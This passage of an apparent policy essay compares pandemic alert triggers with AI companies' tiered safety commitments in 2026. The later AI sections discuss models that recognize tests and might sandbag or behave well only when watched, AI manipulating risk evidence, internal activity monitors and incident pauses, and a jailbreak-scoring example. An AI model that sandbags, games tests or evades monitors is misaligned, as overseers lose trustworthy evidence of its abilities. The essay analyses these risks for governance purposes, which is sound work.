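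The time for gathering evidence is also short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months of June, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. At the end of June, Nextgov reported that openly available Chinese models were starting to show similar abilities. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, restricting the hosted one mainly hinders defenders.

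A developer can't release model weights on a trial basis, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Before publication, the developer can give access to a small group and then to a larger one, but it has to gather the evidence about misuse before it publishes the weights.

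## Alert levels and vaccine pauses in pandemic response

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decide when to open the next level of access to a model. In a fully designed tiered response, the authority says in advance which observations will raise or lower the level. Many governments built such systems during the COVID-19 pandemic, and daily counts of hospital patients let researchers check how well these triggers worked.

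### How Austin chose its triggers

In spring 2020, local leaders in the Austin, Texas area, home to about 2.2 million people, wanted to know when to lock down again and when to reopen. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) worked out an answer in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*.

They first chose an indicator: the number of COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital each day, averaged over seven days to smooth out chance variation and weekly reporting patterns. They preferred it to confirmed cases, which depended on how many people got tested, and to deaths, which came weeks after infection.

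Duque and colleagues then simulated the epidemic with a model in which susceptible people catch the virus, become infectious, and then recover or die, some after a hospital stay. They assumed that a lockdown would cut transmission by 90% and milder precautions would cut it by 40%. They ran 300 simulations because chance affects how an outbreak develops.

Finally, they searched for the trigger that needed the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of hospital beds at 1% or less. They found that a lockdown should start when average admissions passed 80 a day before the end of September 2020, or 215 a day after that. They expected this to require 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. An arbitrary trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but with over 150 more days of lockdown.

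These triggers protected hospitals but did little else. Duque and colleagues projected 2,929 deaths with the triggers and 2,957 with no further lockdowns, although the second figure excludes deaths caused by full hospitals. A continuous 555-day lockdown would have kept deaths to about 81, but the researchers assumed the city could not sustain one. They therefore treated hospital capacity as a fixed limit and minimized days of lockdown. Anyone who uses the method has to make a similar choice about what to limit and what to minimize before doing any calculations.

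Yang, Sürer and colleagues extended the system to four stages in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). The last column of the table gives R, the average number of people each infected person infects, assuming nobody is immune. An epidemic grows when R is above 1.

| Stage | Average daily admissions | Example measures | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | Advice to wear masks and keep a distance | 2.29 |
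| Yellow | 10 to 20 | Compulsory masks, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 1.87 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | No indoor dining or medium-sized gatherings | 1.45 |
| Red | Above 120 | An order to stay at home | 1.02 |

Yang and colleagues assumed that a day in each stage is ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below, so one red day counts the same as 100 yellow days. They looked for the least burdensome set of thresholds that kept intensive care within its 331 beds in at least 95% of simulations. The factor of ten is a judgment about how much people mind each stage, and a different factor could have produced different thresholds.

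### Why the red stage begins at 120

If each patient stays in hospital for seven days, a threshold of 120 admissions a day on average means that hospitals hold roughly 840 COVID-19 patients when it is reached. (The length of stay and the growth rates below are invented.) Yang and colleagues estimated that about 30% of hospital patients needed intensive care by August 2020. At that rate, 252 of the 840 patients would need intensive care, leaving 79 intensive care beds free.

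A lockdown does not reduce admissions at once, because the people arriving at hospital this week caught the virus earlier. If the delay is two weeks and admissions grow by 2% a day, the number of intensive care patients rises by about 32%, to roughly 332, which just fills the beds. If the city waited until the beds were full, at about 158 admissions a day, it would need over 430 beds two weeks later. A trigger of 60 admissions a day would be safer, but it would start the lockdown five weeks earlier.

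A lagging indicator needs a trigger threshold low enough to leave room for all the growth that will happen before the measure takes effect. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, which modelled Austin's first wave, projected that acting two weeks later would bring the peak forward by four weeks and cause a shortage of intensive care beds.

The right threshold also depends on conditions that can change. If admissions grew by 4% a day, the 79 free beds would last one week instead of two. In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. In the example, 95 admissions a day would fill 200 beds, so a trigger of 120 would come too late. To keep the two-week margin, the city would have to act at about 72 admissions a day.

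### Austin's rule against simpler ones

Yang and colleagues tested their thresholds against four alternatives in simulations covering the year from October 2020. One used only the yellow and red stages. Another aimed to protect hospital beds in general instead of intensive care. The third copied France's alert system, and the fourth copied a guideline from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| Rule | Trigger for the strictest stage | Median days in that stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
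|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| French | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did worse than Austin's on both measures. It triggers a lockdown when intensive care beds fill, which happens after admissions rise, so the lockdown starts late and has to last longer. The Harvard rule is safe but requires three times as many days of lockdown as Austin's.

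Having intermediate stages cut the time in lockdown from 65 days to 14, which supports the earlier argument for partial measures, but Austin would spend much of the winter in the orange stage. The comparison also favors Austin's rule, because Yang and colleagues had tuned the rule to this epidemic model and this city.

That winter, after hospital capacity fell, the researchers advised lowering the triggers for the orange and red alert levels. The city did not announce the change until admissions began to rise, because it worried about losing public trust. It moved to red on December 23, and the number of intensive care patients peaked on January 12, just below the limit of 200. By late March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas.

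The alert system doesn't account for all of that difference, because cities' residents also differ in age, wealth and willingness to follow advice. It did keep the hospitals within capacity, though only barely. Delaying the announcement was questionable, because people can prepare for a trigger only if they know what it is. A city that revises its triggers privately loses some of the benefit of fixing them in advance.

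Duque and colleagues also wanted officials to keep some discretion. An outbreak in one nursing home could push hospital admissions over the threshold even if the virus wasn't spreading in the rest of the city, and a lockdown would then be unnecessary.

### Preventing flicker between levels

Suppose average admissions hover around 120. With a single threshold at that level, the city might order people to stay home on Monday, when the average is 121, and lift the order on Thursday, when it is 119, which would make it very hard to run a business.

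The usual remedy is to set one threshold for tightening and a lower one for relaxing. *Containing a pandemic* (2020) compares this to a "lazy switch", which doesn't flip back as soon as the reading dips. In *A network model of Italy*, for instance, a region tightens its restrictions when COVID-19 patients need 20% of its intensive care beds and relaxes them only when that share falls to 10%. Fluctuations between the two figures don't change the restrictions.

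Austin used the same threshold to tighten and to relax restrictions but required each stage to last at least two weeks. In the earlier version, Duque and colleagues added a second condition for reopening, that COVID-19 patients fill less than 60% of the beds available for them. Britain planned to move areas into stricter tiers rapidly if infections grew dramatically but, from 2021, to wait at least 28 days before moving any area into a lower one, according to a government paper on the December 2020 tiers released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

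When a danger grows exponentially, it makes sense to relax restrictions more slowly than to tighten them, because an unnecessary week of restrictions wastes only that week, while a week's delay in restoring them lets infections multiply. But setting separate thresholds for closing and reopening can't prevent slower cycles. *Social distancing and mask-wearing could avoid recurrent stay-at-home restrictions* simulated New York City with separate thresholds. If people took no other precautions, the city still closed four times in a year, because the epidemic grew back after each reopening.

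Researchers disagree about how low to set the thresholds. Duque and colleagues found that a low trigger meant far more lockdown. *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management* reports that high thresholds brought little economic relief, because restrictions could ease only for short periods. The results probably differ because the epidemics end differently in the two models. In Duque and colleagues' Austin model, 79% of people had been infected by October 2021, and their immunity ended the epidemic. In the other model, only about 5% were immune after two years, so tolerating more infections did not bring the end closer. A high threshold is therefore easier to defend when the danger will end on its own than when ending it depends on a vaccine.

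A trigger must also cover the right area. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulated a rule that locked down all of England at 2,240 new cases a day and reopened it at 896. The rule prevented a second national peak with only 19 days of lockdown but missed an outbreak in Leicester that was too small to noticeably raise the national figure.

### England's regional tiers

England tried regional triggers in October 2020. Tier 1 limited gatherings to six people and closed pubs at 10 p.m. Tier 2 also banned households from mixing indoors. Tier 3 closed pubs that did not serve meals and banned households from meeting in private gardens. Ministers assigned each area to a tier using infection rates, hospital pressure and other factors, but published no formula like Austin's. The system lasted three weeks, until a national lockdown replaced it on November 5. A stricter version of the tiers returned in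 December.

Several groups have tried to measure the effect of each tier. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* (Davies, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) inferred it from phone location data and surveys of how many people each person met. *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Laydon, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) estimated R in 310 local areas from cases, deaths and blood tests, and tried to separate the tiers' effects from national trends. SPI-M-O, the government's modelling advisory group, reviewed early results in its *Statement on tiers in England and other measures in the Devolved Nations* (2020).

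*Evaluating the impacts of tiered restrictions introduced in England* (Zhang, Owen and colleagues, 2022) compared tier 3 neighborhoods with "synthetic" ones built from tier 2 neighborhoods, the method that Kreitmeir and Raschky used for Italy. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for hospital admissions.

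| Study | Effect of tier 2 | Effect of tier 3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | R down 2% | R down 10% | Just before the tier began |
| Laydon and colleagues | R down 6% | R down 23% | The underlying trend |
| SPI-M-O | R down about 10% | R down by a quarter to a half | Tier 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | | 14% fewer infections in October, 20% fewer in December | Tier 2 |
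| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | | 17% fewer hospital admissions in December | Tier 2 |

The estimates vary so much partly because they use different comparisons. Another problem is that ministers put areas into tier 3 because infections there were high, and people who see neighbors falling ill may become more careful whatever the rules. An analyst who credits all of that caution to tier 3 will overestimate its effect. Laydon and colleagues found that transmission had started to decline in late September, before the tiers existed. Many tier 3 areas also had extra local restrictions.

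The studies agree that tier 3 reduced transmission most, followed by tier 2 and then tier 1, for which Laydon and colleagues detected no added effect. Whether a tier could stop the epidemic growing depended on the starting value of R, which averaged 1.3 just before the tiers began. Tier 2's 6% reduction would lower an R of 1.3 to 1.22, so the epidemic would keep growing. Tier 3's 23% reduction would lower it to 1.0, so the epidemic would stop growing but not shrink. Laydon and colleagues estimated that R would have been below 1 in 93% of areas at the start of November if all of them had been in tier 3, compared with the actual 29%. *The UK's Four Nations' Autumn Interventions* (2020) reports that infections were still growing in four of the 43 areas under tier 3.

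The trigger was badly chosen. SPI-M-O pointed out that if an area moves up only when infections are common, places with few infections have the weakest rules, so infections there grow fastest and catch up with the worst areas. This is roughly what happened that autumn. SPI-M-O recommended using the growth rate as well as the level of infection, and adding a tier 4 for places where tier 3 failed. It also recommended applying tiers to larger areas, because people travel between neighboring districts.

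In *Module 2 Report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions in the pandemic, Hallett concluded that England's tiers were "unlikely to be effective". She contrasted England with Scotland, which used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Her verdict is fair if the aim was to reverse the epidemic, but the tiers were better than no new restrictions. Davies and colleagues projected 58,500 deaths between October and March with no new restrictions, 48,600 with the tiers alone, and 36,800 if a four-week lockdown followed.

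### The pauses of two vaccines

Vaccines presented the opposite problem, because restricting them could itself lead to deaths. In March 2021 several European countries stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. On March 11 the European Medicines Agency opened an investigation into 15 cases of clots in deep veins and 22 of clots in the lungs, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members had suspended the vaccine by March 16.

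The agency announced on March 18 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but it did not rule out a link with the clots and added a warning to the leaflet. Many countries resumed vaccination within days, after a pause of about a week. According to *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events*, British regulators advised on April 7 that people under 30 should be offered a different vaccine where possible. This narrower measure kept the vaccine available to older people, who were in much more danger from COVID-19.

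The American pause started with fewer cases. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had been authorized for emergency use since late February. On April 13 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six recipients developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes the cases. Vaccination resumed ten days later, on April 23, with a warning about the clots.

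Six reports of a very rare harm can be stronger evidence than 37 reports of a common one. Clots in the legs and lungs are common, so some will occur by chance among millions of vaccinated people. Clots in the brain's veins combined with low platelets are extremely rare, so a handful of cases soon after vaccination is hard to explain as coincidence. Doctors in Europe had described similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, and researchers eventually linked this rare combination to that vaccine. A good trigger for a pause therefore depends on both the number of reports and how unusual the reported harm is.

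The clotting risk was small. *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* reports eight severe clotting events, one of them fatal, among about seven million Americans who had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, or roughly one in a million. If ten days without a vaccine exposed a person to a ten-in-a-million chance of dying of COVID-19 (an invented figure), pausing this vaccine would look like a mistake for anyone who could not get another.

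Officials still had reasons to pause. Many Americans could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead of waiting, and nobody knew in April how many cases doctors had missed. The pause gave officials time to look for those cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these clots worse. Europe had fewer doses of other vaccines, so its suspensions were harder to justify on the same evidence.

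### What the pauses did to confidence

The measured effects of vaccine pauses are smaller than critics feared, though the studies don't fully agree. Critics had worried that a pause would frighten people away from all vaccines.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reports two large online surveys in the United States, in which the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause and then leveled off. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. Reactions depended on how much people trusted health authorities, and people put off by the pause were less inclined to take any vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's. But the surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without a pause. The unvaccinated group was also changing as willing people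 got vaccinated and left it.

Europe offers a better comparison, because some countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference between the two groups in later uptake, either of all vaccines together or of AstraZeneca's alone. It advises regulators not to depart from their usual safety procedures just because they are worried about public confidence.

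In Italy, however, suspending AstraZeneca's vaccine led people to switch to Pfizer's, according to a 2022 study by Deiana and colleagues cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. The switch was larger in regions where people searched Google more often for side effects.

Both findings could be true. News of the suspensions crossed borders, so people in countries that never paused may also have turned away from AstraZeneca's vaccine. The European comparison found a similar shift away from it in all the countries studied. If the news caused that shift, comparing countries that paused with those that didn't would miss most of the suspensions' effect on demand for that vaccine. The evidence is more consistent on vaccination overall. None of these studies found a large, lasting drop, and people who had an alternative seem to have taken it.

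### The World Health Organization's emergency levels

For years the main international health alert had only two levels. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) could either declare a "public health emergency of international concern" or not. This was awkward when experts disagreed. On January 22 and 23, 2020, the committee advising the WHO on the new coronavirus split over whether it was an emergency. The WHO had no lesser alert to issue in the meantime, and it declared an emergency a week later. It called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, but that term had no legal effect under the regulations.

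Governments began negotiating changes to the International Health Regulations in 2022 and proposed over 300 amendments. *To tier or not to tier* describes how some countries wanted a traffic-light system of graded alerts, with a lower level that would let the WHO issue a warning before an outbreak became an international emergency. Drafts called this level an "intermediate alert" and later an "early action alert".

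The amendments that governments adopted on June 1, 2024, left out the lower level and added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an outbreak of a communicable disease must already be an international emergency and require rapid, coordinated international action. It must also be spreading widely between and within countries, exceeding what health systems can handle, and causing substantial social and economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because high risk is enough, the WHO can act before hospitals are full.

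The new level may help with sharing vaccines and coordinating governments once an outbreak is clearly serious. It does little to address the original complaint, which was about the early weeks of an outbreak, when experts disagree. As in England, negotiators agreed more easily on the levels than on what would make anyone act early.

The amendments came into force on September 19, 2025, but 11 countries rejected them, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. The WHO still can't compel a government to act at either level, so each government decides for itself how to respond. In Austin, by contrast, crossing a threshold brought specific restrictions.

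## Tiered responses to AI capabilities and incidents

Several companies have built similar tiered systems out of if-then commitments, although no measure of an AI model's danger is comparable to Austin's daily count of hospital admissions. A company names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and promises to apply certain safeguards if a model passes. For example, a hypothetical company might promise to restrict a model to customers with verified identities if it breaks into a simulated hospital network in three of ten attempts. The company makes this promise before it has such a model, when being strict does not yet cost it any sales.

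### Acting on an unsettled test

Tests often don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It switched on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, although it had not established that the model would give such help. These safeguards include filters, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and tighter security around the model's weights.

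Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its users. The company treated the agent as "High" in biology, a level that calls for extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The balance-of-harms rule supports both decisions, because narrow filters do fairly little harm if they prove unnecessary. But Anthropic's precaution is no longer temporary. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections, whatever later studies find about Opus 4.

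In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to take a much more expensive precaution, because early tests suggested that Astra, the model whose release it was delaying, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra before it was sure the model had reached this level. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-protected systems, starting with safety research.

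OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent more than three weeks running on systems the company considered too weak to contain it.

### How the two companies have changed their promises

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, contained a stronger promise than the current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version now in force took effect on July 8.

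For each threshold, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It does promise to follow the stricter measures if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

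The argument for waiting until other companies also pause is stronger for some dangers than for others, and it is weakest for the company in the lead. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weak filters, attackers can use that one, so a pause by Anthropic prevents little. But if Anthropic has the most capable model in the world and someone steals its weights, the harm comes from Anthropic's model alone, and a pause would have prevented it.

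The rewrite also tightened the policy's disclosure rules. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports, which it aims to have outsiders review, and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will grade itself on them in public.

OpenAI loosened its promises in April 2025. Until then, it had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also moved some risks out of the framework, and now deals with them by restricting political uses in its terms of service.

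OpenAI has since acted more strictly than that change suggested. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. This would move the decision from a model's release to its creation, which makes sense for a model that could do damage inside the company's own network. However, OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star", and although it has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework, it has not yet committed to new rules.

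Critics object that a company which sets its own thresholds can also move them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and the other for novel weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds, because they were guessing about models that did not yet exist when they wrote them. Anthropic (2026) also publishes each new version of its policy with a marked-up comparison, so outsiders can see what changed. But a company that publishes its changes can still make them just when the old rule is about to hurt its interests. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

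### A threshold that depends on a forecast

The threshold for automated research is especially hard to test because it can depend on how fast a whole company is progressing. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling here means making two normal years' progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, which a company would have to achieve in one year. This is much harder than doubling the output of each researcher.

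In August Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

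On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because a doubling counts under the policy whether the company observes it or expects it.

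Tests lag behind AI capabilities, so it is sensible to act on forecasts, which can make up for the lag as Austin's low trigger did. By the time a new model's scores show faster progress, the research that produced the model is over. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

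However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on the company for both the forecast and the reasons to believe it. An earlier trigger that is easier to measure would help, and Anthropic's policy says adding one may be sensible.

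If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to do more work on security and oversight but is not obliged to stop. It will log all critical development activity, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models, and make its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters. For the industry, it recommends security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing weights. This recommendation goes further than Anthropic's own plan, which no longer includes its earlier promise to pause.

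### Models that may recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during tests. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, so that it appears not to have crossed the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

One reply is to look for evidence that is harder for a model to control. Anthropic plans to examine its models' internal activity as well as their answers. OpenAI runs detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, both in tests and during real work. These methods make deception harder, but a detector can only recognize patterns that its developers have learned to look for.

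The problem gets worse as AI does more of the assessment. Anthropic's policy warns that models may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes but would be poor evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

Precautionary activation works better for some safeguards. The company assumes that a model has a dangerous ability until someone shows otherwise, so a poor test score no longer exempts the model from those safeguards. This does not work for every measure, because a company that assumed every danger was present would never train another model.

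### Scoring jailbreaks

Companies also need a way to respond when something goes wrong with a model that is already in use. The dispute over Fable 5 showed what happens without one, when Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether a jailbreak was serious. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
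- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

Anthropic described what would earn a low or a high score on each criterion but gave no numbers, so this example assumes a scale of 0 to 3. A researcher finds a one-sentence prompt that makes a model write working attacks on one brand of industrial controller, something no other public model can do. The prompt works on the first try, and only the researcher knows it. A month later, someone posts it online. A different trick, already popular on social media, gets the model to discuss many kinds of hacking, but only at the level of a library book.

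| Criterion | Secret controller attack | The same attack, posted online | Popular but useless trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 9 |

The controller attack becomes more severe even though the model hasn't changed, so a company has to keep checking its scores after the first report. Adding up the points is also misleading, because it ranks the useless trick as worse than the secret attack even though the trick gives an attacker nothing new. Multiplying the capability gain by the sum of the other three scores would fix this, with the useless trick scoring 0, the secret attack 12 and the posted attack 21.

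By Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would have scored close to zero for capability gain. Officials could have argued for a higher score, but both sides would at least have been arguing about how much capability the jailbreak added.

Anthropic presented the scale as "a work in progress" and promised more details. It had decided how to respond only to the most severe class, for which it would start deploying fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. If only cases like that triggered a rapid response, the response would come too late, as under the French hospital rule.

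OpenAI built a faster tiered process for incidents inside the company. Simple detectors watch a model's activity and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This trigger is well designed because uncertainty leads to a pause, and nobody has to prove there was a breach first. However, the monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

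### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Lawmakers have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and they can use the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act.

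| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
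| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU code allows companies more time to report a death than a power failure, probably because officials can still limit the damage from a failure that is spreading. The time limit starts when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the harm, even if it is still investigating.

California's longer deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days. The Fable order lasted only 18 days, so a report could have arrived when the episode was almost over. A proposal in California would set a 48-hour deadline. But the Fable jailbreak probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident, because California's definition mostly covers events that have already injured someone or caused a catastrophe, along with models that deceive their developers to escape control.

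These laws also require companies to report incidents but not to restrict the models involved. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but what it does to a model after an incident still depends largely on its own policies.

### Slowing down

The strongest step a company can take on its own is to slow the development of new models. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after the early signs about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In mid-August it was still holding off on its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

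Anthropic followed on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for laws to control the pace of AI and described what his company was already doing. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making future models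 more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, put that delay into their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

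A six-week delay could lose Anthropic much of its lead over OpenAI, but it would hardly change when someone builds a dangerous model. The company's research continues during the delay, and the training run, once it starts, can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

The 14-day wait matters more in the model because it applies again to each new generation.

| Limit | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
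|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, for which Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately. All the figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has only promised an experiment. Amodei proposed the longer wait as a legal requirement. Gould and Bostock explain that even this delays ASI by only a few months because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact numbers deserve little trust, since nobody has observed AI research automating itself, but the explanation is convincing.

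The statistician Olle Häggström considers the offer close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway progress and the most dangerous systems. Even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits would add only 12 weeks. Häggström wants the companies to stop altogether. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models at a capability threshold. A cap would avoid most of the disputes about tests, because an inspector can measure computing power without knowing how dangerous a model is.

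Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Modest delays are useful if a year or two of careful work can make the risk very small, as Amodei seems to think. They are far too short if the work needs many years, as Lifland believes, and no American company can provide the additional time alone.

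Anthropic's six-week pause is meant to improve security, so it could be worthwhile even if it postpones nothing, provided the company uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal. The public will find this hard to judge. Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), but the company decides what counts as satisfactory. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly an employee's access, and they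 would be better placed than a whistleblower to check how its computers were used in December.

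## Who may act when authorities disagree

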